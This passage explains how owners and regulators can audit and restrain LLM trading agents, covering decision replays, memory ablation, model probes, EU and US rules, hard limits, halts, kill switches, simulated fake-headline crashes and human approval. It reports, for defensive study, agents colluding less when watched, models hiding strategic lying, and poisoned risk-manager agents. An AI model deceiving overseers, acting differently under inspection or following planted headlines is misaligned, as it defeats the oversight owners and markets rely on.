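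Whether a replay produces the same replies depends heavily on how the firm runs the model. A hosting company usually processes many customers' requests together, and the mix can change how the chips round their sums. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) describes trading agents whose model ran on the researchers' own machines, with software that removed this effect. Identical prompts returned identical replies in more than 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart. If an order depends on 20 such calls, about 96% of replays should match throughout.

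A single replay that differs is therefore weak evidence of tampering. If an agent normally produces the same order in 80% of replays, and a reviewer replays 50 of its past orders, about 40 should match. A result of 37 would be unremarkable, but 25 would be very unlikely unless something had changed, such as the model version. Honest firms could fail a rule that every replay must match. Even an agent that repeats itself 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of matching ten orders in a row.

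A perfect match doesn't prove that the decision was good, either. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), also by Khatchadourian, notes that an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact every time, and that a log may not preserve what actually ran. In the Nvidia trade, the agent would probably buy again in most replays, because the saved input still contains the false note.

### Removing the headline

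To find out why the agent bought, the reviewer can change one thing and rerun the decision, as with the withdrawal at 14:02. That false headline had arrived one minute before the decision. The Nvidia headline arrived four days before the second order, so what the reviewer deletes, and on which day, matters a great deal:

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Delete the headline from the Day 5 input | Nothing, if only the note is still there |
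| Delete the note from memory on Day 5 | Whether the order depended on the note |
| Delete the headline on Day 1 and rerun every step since | Whether the agent would have written the note anyway |

If the agent buys in 17 of 20 replays with the note and in 4 of 20 without it, the note was probably a main cause of the order. The third test is the most complete but the noisiest, because each step can go differently and the differences add up over five days.

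Deleting items one at a time can also miss a real cause. If a genuine analyst report on Day 4 also favoured Nvidia, the agent might buy after seeing either the report or the note alone. Deleting just one of them would not change the decision, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination of ten pieces of information would take 1,024 versions of the input, or about 20,000 runs at 20 runs per version. The reviewer would instead delete related items in groups, then split up any group that changes the decision.

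*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a live investing system that can change its own instructions. When it does, software reruns saved inputs with the old and new versions and compares which shares the agent adds, drops or resizes. The software also repeats runs with the old instructions to measure how much the model's choices vary without a change. The live test logged 1,632 model calls, but the system saved complete inputs only from 12 April onwards, so earlier decisions cannot be rerun exactly.

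### Looking inside the model

If the model's weights are open, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes while making a decision. A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as the one that appears when a model reads manipulated data. A sparse autoencoder breaks the numbers down into thousands of features, some of which correspond to ideas that people can name.

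The most useful methods change a model's internal activity as well as read it. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025), which Ren and colleagues describe, located concepts such as risk aversion inside a model and strengthened or weakened them. A reviewer of the Nvidia trade could try to weaken whatever represents a positive outlook in the model and see whether the agent still buys. Like deleting the note, this would test what caused the trade, but from inside the model.

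Results so far are mixed. In Lee and Park's experiment, also in the survey, probes could detect when someone had manipulated a pricing agent's data, but not whether the resulting prices were harmful. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features failed to detect strategic lying in one test but showed some clear patterns on 149 prompts about insider trading. Those prompts offered a plain choice between legal and illegal conduct, which is easier to recognise than a subtly misleading trade report.

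Given these results, the survey seems to overrate inspection, for now, by ranking it above reruns. A rerun directly shows what the agent does, while an internal feature may have a misleading label. Outsiders also can't inspect a model if its developer keeps the weights private, as most leading developers do.

### What the rules require

Exchanges, brokers and regulators keep order audit trails, which record what a firm ordered, when, and through whom. If a fixed program made the trade, an investigator can usually reconstruct why from these records and the program's code. If an AI agent made it, the records show the order but not why the agent placed it.

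Ren and colleagues trace the gap to older rules, which assume that someone wrote down the logic behind a decision, that the firm's books describe the system's state, and that an approved version behaves the same way until somebody changes it. An LLM agent can break all three assumptions because its logic is in the weights, its memory is stored outside the firm's books, and a hosting company can replace the model without notice.

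American banks have the least specific guidance. In April 2026, the regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, from 2011, with SR 26-2. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and fast-changing, though banks should still use their general risk management to choose suitable controls. The guidance is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and creates no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators planned to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI.

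A bank could sensibly apply some of the guidance to agents anyway. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to force a change. It also calls for banks to check models they buy from suppliers.

European guidance comes closer to covering trading agents. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats trading as algorithmic when a computer sets any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, even if a person approves the order afterwards. This reading covers an agent that proposes orders for approval, but not one that only points out an opportunity to a person who then places the order without an algorithm.

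A firm covered by the briefing must approve, time-stamp and record every change that could alter the algorithm's behaviour, including a new data feed or a retrained model. It remains fully responsible for algorithms from outside suppliers, and its contracts should give it access to their data, test documents and records. It must also be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. This warning applies well to an agent's memory, which every trade can alter.

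The briefing is not binding, although the trading rules it interprets are. It also doesn't specify how a firm should prove that an explanation is true, so a firm could satisfy a careless examiner with the agent's own explanation, which the survey ranks as the weakest evidence.

Rules on storage leave a similar gap. American brokers must keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that can restore the original. The European Union's AI Act requires firms to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but algorithmic trading is not on its high-risk list. Ren and colleagues conclude that neither rule settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved news and memory changes as records. Until regulators decide, a firm can delete the note from Day 1 even if it keeps a complete record of the order from Day 5.

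### Examining many firms at once

A supervisor cannot read every agent's decisions, and firms that keep records in different forms are hard to compare, so Ren and colleagues propose a standard examination package. In a workable version, the supervisor would pick a random sample of past orders from each firm, request the full record of each order, and have the firm replay them while an examiner watches. The firm would report how many replays matched and explain the rest. The supervisor could also compare the fills with exchange data it already holds.

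The package should also show which tools each agent has called, how large its orders have been and how often people have overridden it. A change of instructions can lead an agent to trade more often or use a new tool long before anyone updates its official description. Supervisors generally expect closer review of riskier models, and these figures would help them spot an agent whose risk rating is now too low.

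With comparable records, a supervisor could also measure herding in live markets. The survey suggests a measure that Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny introduced in 1992 for investment funds:

herding = |share of buyers in one stock − share of buyers overall| − the gap expected by chance

Suppose 20 agents trade Nvidia on a day when half of all agents' trades are purchases. If 17 of the 20 buy, their share of purchases is 85%, which is 35 percentage points from the overall share. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points among 20 independent agents, so the measure subtracts 9 from 35 and gives 26 points. None of the reviewed studies has applied it to agents in a live market. A high value doesn't identify the cause, but the inputs in the package would show whether the 17 buyers had read the same false headline.

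Reading all these records would take many people, so Ren and colleagues suggest that a language model review them first. The model would have read-only access, come from a different model family than the agents under review, and have to cite a record for each finding. A person would check the cited records before accepting the finding. This is still a proposal, but a supervisor could test it with little effort by planting a fault in a simulated agent. In the Nvidia case, a good reviewer would flag the orders on Days 3 and 5 but not the bond trade.

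Agents may behave differently when they know that someone is watching. In a simulated auction by Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), also in the survey, oversight by a regulator reduced collusion. This is useful if the oversight is permanent, but if the effect lasts only as long as an inspection, records of past orders are better evidence of how agents usually behave than a test announced in advance.

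### A minimum record for one order

The table adapts the survey's record of the Day 5 order. The last column lists where a reviewer can check each item without relying on the agent.

| Keep | For the Day 5 order | Check against |
|---|---|---|
| Complete input | Instructions, prices and news exactly as the model received them, with arrival times | The news provider's and exchange's archives |
| Memory used | "Outlook positive", written on Day 1 because of the headline | A log of memory changes that the agent cannot edit |
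| Model and settings | Version, temperature and supporting software | A proof of inference, or the hosting company's records |
| Tool calls | Every request and reply, in order | The tool suppliers' logs |
| Stated reason | "Upgrade signals upside", at 90% | Reruns with the note removed |
| Intended order | Buy 1,000 shares, within a limit of 3,000 | The log of the software that enforces the limit |
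| Authorisation | The desk head's approval, with the time | The approval system's log |
| Result | 800 shares bought | The broker's confirmation |

Software outside the agent should write this record as events happen, and a hash on a public ledger can show that nobody altered it later. The firm should also keep the applicable parts of this record for cycles that end without an order. The Nvidia agent placed no order on Day 1, so a firm that logged only orders would have lost the Day 1 headline that caused the later ones.

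Storage is cheap enough for a firm to keep every record. At 100 kilobytes per decision, or roughly 30 pages of text, an agent that decides every half hour would produce about 430 megabytes of records a year. Keeping the records confidential is harder, so the firm has to control who can read them as carefully as it controls who can change them.

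## Setting limits and halts that work without the model

Records help a reviewer understand a bad order after it has lost money. To stop the order before it reaches the exchange, an owner needs software between the agent and the exchange that works whatever the model decides. This software can enforce hard limits, which cap position, order size or loss. It can also apply an automatic halt, which freezes the agent's orders without waiting for the model or a person. A kill switch lets a person cancel the agent's open orders and block new ones.

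### What the rules already require

Most of these controls are older than LLM agents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. A firm's software must block any order that is unusually large or priced too far from the market, and it must cap the number of messages the firm sends to an exchange. It must also count how often a strategy has run and, after a set number of repeats, switch the system off until a designated employee turns it back on.

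RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders, so the firm has to know which algorithm sent each one. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a mix of switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw every order or any subset of them. Staff must receive alerts within five seconds of an unusual event, and some of the people watching must be independent of the trader. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a companion regulation in the FCA's handbook, also requires exchanges to have policies for suspending a member's access and cancelling its orders.

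In America, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 to limit the losses brokers could suffer through direct access to an exchange, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A broker with such access must reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The rule covers automated orders but not futures, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot loosen them.

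This protects the agent's owner less than it might seem to. A customer with $100,000 in cash can lose all of it without exceeding any credit threshold, because the broker has lent nothing. Neither rule sets monetary amounts for the limits, so firms choose their own.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes how, on 1 August 2012, a deployment error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused one server to run code that the firm had stopped using years earlier. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that the firm's controls had failed to stop the orders before they reached the market, and it brought its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5.

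### When an exchange pauses trading

A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that pauses trading for everyone after a large price move. After the 2010 flash crash, American exchanges tested pauses for individual stocks, then proposed replacing them with Limit Up-Limit Down, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The SEC approved Limit Up-Limit Down as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

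The LULD Plan sets a price band around a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. Shares of large companies normally cannot trade more than 5% above or below the reference price, and for most smaller companies the limit is 10%. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. The plan applies only during regular trading hours, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

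Because the band follows an average, a price that falls over several minutes can stay inside it. Suppose a $100 share drops steadily by $2 a minute. After four minutes it trades at $92. The average over the last five minutes is $96.80, so the lower edge of the band is $91.96, and trading continues. If the share had dropped $8 in one second, the band would have stopped it at $95.

### What published agents leave out

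Wang and Saxena checked whether designers of LLM trading agents had adopted such controls. They searched 127 papers and found 15 that described a complete agent in enough detail to rate, including TradingAgents, FinMem and FinAgent. No paper described a halt that works without waiting for the model. None described an agent that both recorded where a news story came from and required a second source before trading on it.

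Seven of the 15 designs had released code, and none of that code enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. A stop-loss is an instruction to sell once the price has fallen by a set amount. In TradingAgents, the model fills in a stop-loss field when it writes its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its code contains neither. FinMem has a cautious mode that its developers left switched off.

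Speed is a problem too. TradingAgents took more than four minutes to reach a decision in its fastest configuration. If a halt has to wait for that decision, most of a flash crash may be over before trading stops.

The seven releases are research prototypes, and none can send an order to a broker. Anyone who connects one to a real account also gets whatever controls the broker has, so a deployed agent may have limits that are missing from the released code. The audit relied partly on a language model that had seen the papers' ratings, which may have influenced its judgment, but a separate text search confirmed that the order code was absent. The findings matter most for people who copy a popular design and assume its risk agent will stop a bad trade.

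### How three models react to a fake headline

Wang and Saxena tested three smaller models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) to measure what a missing limit could cost. Each model held 300 shares of one company, received recent prices and had to buy, sell or hold. Some prompts included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. A different prompt, with summaries from analysts and a warning from a risk manager, made little difference.

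Without the headline, Luna never traded on price alone. DeepSeek sold 89% of the time when the position was already losing money and the price had dropped 6% in five minutes. Gemini sometimes sold too, but it often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares.

The researchers also tested the models on versions of real hoaxes. In 2000, a fake press release cut the value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything when shown a version of it. They responded differently to a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Luna nearly always held its shares, and usually wrote that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold 28% of the time when the post named Barack Obama, and when it didn't sell, it often mentioned the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax. When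 the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold 96% of the time, apparently because it no longer recognised the hoax.

### Four hundred agents in one market

Wang and Saxena then put agents that made decisions the way the models had into a simulated market, where a single stock worth $100 a share traded for an hour. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Ordinary investors, here called bargain hunters, bought whenever the price was below $100 and sold whenever it was above.

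The fake headline alone lowered the price by only 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents in the market, it caused a crash of at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents, it did so in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more agents running any of the three models, it did so in every run. With 400 agents, their owners each ended up with about $1,560 (5.2%) less than if they had held their shares. An attacker could profit by selling borrowed shares before posting the headline and buying them back after the price fell.

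The simulation's own numbers help explain the crash. Bargain hunters buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below $100, so under steady selling the price settles where their buying matches the sales:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall about $2.50. In the simulation it fell 2.6%. The headline reaches about 373 of the 400 DeepSeek agents, and they sell nearly as many shares in four minutes, or 467 a second, so the price should fall about $5.80. The average fall was larger, at about 9.6%, probably because some orders arrived close together and liquidity in the simulation shrank as the price became more volatile.

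Agents could also make a crash worse when there was no fake news. In Wang and Saxena's simulation of a crash like the one in 2010, a large seller drove the price down 9.2%. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents increased the fall to 17.3%, because the agents sold as their losses grew. With Gemini agents the fall was 10.8%, and with Luna agents it stayed at 9.2%.

### What each control achieved

Wang and Saxena tested three controls. An automatic halt froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits kept each agent to 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position, or $900. The third control ignored a headline until a second source confirmed it.

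The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. For the headline, the other two models gave almost identical results.

| Controls | Fake headline | Ten-minute sell program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
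| Second news source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking a second source worked best against the headline but did nothing when agents reacted to the price. The check also fails if the second outlet copies the first. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs with the headline still crashed, but none did once the researchers added the halt and the hard limits.

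Hard limits were slower to help after the headline because the agents sold before they had lost any money. With hard limits alone, 6% of the runs with the headline crashed. The halt was the most useful single control because it responded to the price, regardless of what had caused the selling.

The exchange pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The sales took about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, as in the $92 example. In the 2010-sized crash, trading paused about twice per run, but DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

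Ordinary order checks would probably have missed the headline crash too. Each agent sold 300 shares that it owned, at the market price, in a single $30,000 order, so a limit on order size or repeated orders would be unlikely to block the sale. A broker serving all 400 customers might notice the combined selling, but probably not if the customers were split among 40 brokers with ten each.

### Why a loss limit should not trigger a sale

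The hard limits in the experiment stopped an agent from trading but did not sell its shares. Many investors would instead choose a stop-loss, which sells the shares to prevent further losses. When Wang and Saxena replaced the trading stop with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, the share price collapsed by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks.

The first stop-loss sales lowered the price enough to trigger others, which triggered still more. In this market, each share sold lowers the price by at least $0.0004 before anyone buys in response. If all 400 agents sold their combined 120,000 shares at nearly the same moment, the price would drop by at least $48. Bargain hunters could not buy fast enough to prevent it. The automatic halt did not help either, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

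The process is the same as in a chain of forced liquidations, though far more severe than the chain on Hyperliquid in October 2025. Real investors buy at different prices and choose different thresholds, which should spread out their sales. An app that gives every customer the same default stop-loss would remove some of that protection.

A stop-loss can still make sense for one small investor in a large market, whose sale hardly affects the price. The danger comes when many investors make the same choice. An agent that only stops trading also leaves its owner exposed to further losses, and a trader who has borrowed money may not be able to wait, because the lender can sell the shares anyway.

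Wang and Saxena also tested whether freezing traps owners in a share whose true value has fallen, in this case by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who had held. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. The owners still lost about 8% but avoided selling at the bottom.

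### Faster models and false alarms

A faster model does not solve the problem. In the 2010-sized crash, the price fell 35.9% when DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute, compared with 17.3% when they made them every four minutes. The faster agents sold sooner, before bargain hunters had bought much. With the halt and hard limits, the fall was 9.2% at either speed.

A sensitive halt sometimes triggers when nothing is wrong. Wang and Saxena set the threshold at three standard deviations of the price change in a calm minute, or a fall of about 0.2% in their market. A single agent's 300-share sale lowers the price by 0.12%, so two agents selling at about the same time could trigger the halt.

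| | False halts per calm hour, at three standard deviations | At five |
|---|---|---|
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 400 Gemini agents | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Each halt lasts ten minutes. Over an American trading day of six and a half hours, the stricter setting would stop DeepSeek agents from trading for about 39 minutes and Gemini agents for more than two and a half hours. The looser setting, five standard deviations, looks like the better trade-off because the halt and hard limits still kept every shock within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

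Someone could also trigger a halt deliberately. In such a thin market, selling about 500 shares would freeze every agent for ten minutes at the stricter setting, and the attacker could trade during the halt. For an agent that supplies liquidity, the halt should shrink its offers in stages instead of cancelling them at once.

### How far to trust the simulation

The number 400 describes a thinly traded share, so it is not a forecast. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, 300 agents scaled up in proportion (to 600, 1,500 and 3,000) crashed the price in 96% to 100% of runs. The 1,500 agents would be about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that Robinhood had reported by September 2026. But their owners would each need about $30,000 of the same share, and the agents would all have to react to the same headline within minutes.

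The share's constant value of $100 is a bigger simplification. Bargain hunters in the simulation know that the headline is false and never run out of money. Real investors might hesitate or sell, which would make the crash worse and the recovery slower. When Wang and Saxena halved the bargain hunters' buying, the 2010-sized crash reached 18.4% without agents and 31.6% with 400.

The agents were also simpler than real ones. They had to answer at once and could not search for another report, although Luna's replies to some of the hoaxes suggest it might have done so if it could. With 200 DeepSeek agents, giving them five different investing styles cut the share of headline runs that crashed to 4%, but all runs with 400 agents still crashed.

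Timing mattered more. Real agents do not share a four-minute schedule, and when each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, only 13% of headline runs with 400 agents crashed, though 97% did with 600.

The assumption about news is probably too pessimistic. Wang and Saxena let the headline reach 14 of every 15 agents because 14 of the 15 designs read news, but real agents that read news might not all read the same story. When the headline reached only half the simulated agents, no run with 200 agents crashed, but every run with 400 did.

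The simulated exchange pause may be slightly too weak. Under the real rule, the reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%, so during a fall the band could be a little higher and catch some crashes that the simulation missed. But many thinly traded shares have 10% bands, which would catch fewer crashes.

These weaknesses affect how many agents it takes to cause a crash more than they affect whether the controls work. In all 15 variations that Wang and Saxena tried, the halt and hard limits kept the deepest fall within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents. That is good evidence for putting both controls outside the model, but it all comes from one team's simulation, in which nobody was trying to defeat the halt.

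### Should regulators be able to stop every agent?

Limits on a single agent depend on its owner installing them. In June 2026, Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question to explore in the Bank of England's simulations. Headlines such as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* made the idea better known. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

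One argument for a market-wide switch is that each firm can see little of the others' orders. Another is that the existing pause can miss a crash that takes four minutes. Many firms may also have no switch of their own. Wang and Saxena cite a 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures, though the survey covered banks' AI in general, not just trading agents.

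American stock markets already halt trading for everyone when prices fall far enough. According to Webull's *What are Circuit Breakers*, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except late in the day. At 20%, it stops for the rest of the day. These thresholds depend only on prices, so nobody has to decide whether AI caused the fall.

Before using a switch aimed at faulty AI, a regulator would have to decide that AI agents were at fault. In one simulated run, the price stood still for four minutes after a false headline, fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. A regulator would have had little time to establish that the headline was false and that agents were responsible for the selling. An automatic trigger would be faster, but it could stop trading after real news.

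To stop only the agents, an exchange would also have to recognise their orders. RTS 6 requires firms to know which algorithm sent each order, which would help. But a retail customer's agent may trade through the same account as the customer, and blockchains have no central operator who could switch agents off.

The strongest objection to a switch that removes all agents at once is that some of them may be buying, and removing them would leave fewer buyers for everyone else's sales. The halt in Wang and Saxena's simulation worked partly because the bargain hunters were not agents and kept buying. A switch could also encourage traders to sell early, while they still can, and it would be an attractive target for attackers.

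A narrower switch would avoid some of these problems. If regulators knew which model and version each agent used, they could suspend new orders from one faulty version and leave other agents trading. They could also require brokers to halt agents' orders automatically, at somewhat different thresholds so that the halts did not all trigger at once. The simulations Breeden described would be a good way to compare these options with a full stop, especially if some of the simulated agents supply liquidity.

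### Limits for a $100,000 account

An owner does not have to wait for regulators. Suppose an agent manages $100,000, trades shares of large American companies every half hour, and has an owner who could tolerate losing about $20,000 in a severe market fall. These settings would be a reasonable start:

| Control | Setting | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted trades | S&P 500 shares, without borrowing, short selling or options | Blocks anything else |
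| All shares together | $60,000, with the rest in cash | Blocks further purchases |
| One company | $6,000, including unfilled orders | Blocks further purchases |
| One order | $1,500, at a price within 1% of the last trade | Blocks the order |
| Pace | One order per company per minute, and $15,000 of trades a day | Blocks further orders |
| News | Two independent sources, or a statement from the company | Keeps an unconfirmed story out of the agent's input |
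| Sudden fall | Five standard deviations of the share's usual one-minute change | Cancels and freezes orders in that share for ten minutes |
| Loss in one day | $1,500 | Cancels all open orders and freezes the agent until a person restarts it |
| Faulty data | A price more than a minute old, or holdings that don't match the broker's | Freezes the agent until the data is correct |

The $60,000 cap limits the account's losses, which many owners would use a stop-loss to do. If every share fell by a third, the account would lose $20,000, but it wouldn't have to sell anything because the caps only block purchases. If one company went bankrupt, the account would lose at most about $6,000, or somewhat more if the shares had risen since the agent bought them.

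The daily loss limit cannot guarantee a maximum loss, because the account still holds about $58,500 of shares after the limit freezes the agent. If those shares fell a further 10%, the account would lose about another $5,850. The limit does stop the agent from adding to the losses with new trades while a person finds out what went wrong.

The limit should not trigger too often. If the shares typically move by 1% a day, one standard deviation is $600, and a loss of $1,500 is 2.5 standard deviations. If daily moves followed a bell curve, a $1,500 limit would trigger once or twice a year and a $1,200 limit about six times. Large falls are more common than that in real markets.

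For a share with an annual volatility of 25%, one standard deviation over a minute is about 0.08%, so the sudden-fall halt triggers at five times that, or 0.4%. Markets are usually more volatile just after they open, so the owner should replay past months to count the false halts.

The order limits reduce the damage from a fake story that gets past the news check, perhaps because one outlet has rewritten another's report. Suppose the agent decides to sell a $6,000 holding but can sell only $1,500 at first. When other agents sell too and the price drops 0.4% within a minute, the software freezes the remaining $4,500. If the first order sold at 0.3% below the share's true value, the mistake costs about $5, compared with $300 if the agent had sold the whole holding at 5% below its value.

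Splitting orders also helps the market. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 200 agents that split each sale into four parts never crashed the price after the headline, but 400 agents doing the same still did.

The ban on options prevents a less obvious error, in which an agent leaves out one part of a trade and greatly increases the possible loss. Someone who sells a put option promises to buy shares at a fixed price, and can limit the risk by buying a second put with a lower fixed price. Wang and Saxena give an example in which the pair can lose at most $400. If the agent leaves out the second put, the maximum loss is $9,900, even though its market forecast is the same. An owner who allows options should have the software calculate the maximum loss of the whole position before each order.

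The agent must not be able to change any of these settings, so the software needs its own password. The software should also take prices and holdings directly from the exchange and broker. If a smart-contract wallet enforces the limits instead, a price-based halt needs a reliable oracle.

Before depositing any money, the owner should send forbidden orders straight to the limit software. A cautious model might never attempt them, so a test run through the model could pass even if the software did nothing. The owner should also disconnect the price feed and trigger the daily loss limit while an order is partly filled, then check with the broker that no open orders remain.

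## Giving people the power to approve, stop and undo

Limits outside the model can block an order that is too large, but not one that is within the limits and still a bad idea. A firm needs people to judge such orders and to decide when a frozen agent may trade again. They can approve each order before it goes out, watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, or review its trades afterwards.

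| Design | What a person can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each order | Any bad order the person recognises | It is slow, and attention fades |
| Supervise and intervene | Further damage once the person steps in | The person may notice too late |
| Review afterwards | A repeat of the same mistake | Completed trades usually stand |

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a firm's agents propose 400 orders a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each. The reviews take 800 minutes, but the American stock market is open for only 390. Orders arrive about once a minute, faster than one person can review them, so a queue forms immediately. The hundredth order arrives 98 minutes after the market opens and goes out 200 minutes after it opens, when the price that justified it may no longer be available. Even two people working without a break would finish ten minutes after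 the market closes.

Hiring a third reviewer would clear the queue but would not keep anyone alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. In the second system, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve" by the three-hundredth harmless request, so referring more actions can make the system less safe.

For example, suppose ten of the 400 orders are bad. A filter refers 20 orders to a person, including eight of the bad ones, and the person catches 90% of those eight, or about seven. If the person instead checked all 400 and caught only half of the bad ones, they would stop five. These catch rates are invented, but a firm can measure its own by planting bad orders in the queue.

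*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling computer files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do. The study shows how people respond to hundreds of requests, but not how often approval works, because it covers only incidents.

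In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She is probably right about busy agents, given how many actions they take, but the owner of an agent that trades three times a week can easily approve every order.

The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, calls for "visible human oversight" in *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026). The statement does not ask for a person to approve each order, and it leaves firms to decide which boundaries apply and how to supervise and intervene. The accompanying report, *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), says that trading systems should always remain controllable. Both regulators' positions are compatible with letting an agent trade under supervision, as long as a person can actually stop it.

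### Why reviewers miss bad orders

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring is a related problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. An approval screen that opens with "Buy 500 shares, 90% confident" encourages both.

People may not get better at overseeing agents with long experience. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overseers can lose the skills they need to judge an agent's work, and that this can go unnoticed until something fails. Attackers can also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind research that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

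A firm can reduce these problems by changing the approval screen. The screen should show the news, the current holding and the largest possible loss from the order, and reviewers should give their own view before they see the agent's reasons.

Replacing the person with another AI agent is a weaker solution. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) discusses a proposed investment system in which about 50 agents criticise and vote on one another's work. It cites research in which reviewing agents tended to endorse what they were shown, especially when they shared a model with the agent under review. It also cites evidence that adding reviewers sped up agreement but did not reliably improve decisions. A reviewing agent can also be attacked. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Ren and colleagues report that attackers who tricked a team's risk-manager agent reversed its decision on at least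 95% of the days when an attack was possible.

Companies that build agent platforms are moving towards fewer approval requests. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft argues that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm some actions and hand over control of others so the person can change the details.

Fixed rules could approve 380 of the 400 orders as routine and refer the other 20 to a person, who could spend ten minutes on each and finish in three hours and 20 minutes. The rules might refer unusually large orders, for example, or the first purchase of a company's shares. They should not rely on the agent's stated confidence, which is often too high.

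Somebody should also review a random sample of the orders that passed. If 2% of them are bad, checking 20 a day gives a 33% chance of finding at least one on the first day and an 87% chance within five days. This assumes the reviewer recognises a bad order, which is easier after the market closes, when nobody is waiting for a decision.

### Separating the proposal from the permission

Human approval achieves little if the agent can send an order without it, or change the order afterwards. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose a design that prevents both. The model can suggest a trade, but only software outside the model can permit it. For the pump order, it would work like this:

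1. **People set the mandate.** They authorise the agent to buy British shares, with no holding above £6,000, until a certain date. The mandate names a person who is responsible for the agent.
2. **The agent proposes a trade.** It fills in a fixed form: buy 500 shares of the pump manufacturer at no more than £10.05. It can attach its reasons, but they don't count towards permission.
3. **A fixed rule layer checks the proposal.** This ordinary program checks the agent's identity, the mandate, the current policy, the limits and any human approval the trade needs. It either refuses and records the reason, or issues a token.
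4. **The token covers that exact trade.** It is a signed digital permit that contains a hash of the order, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
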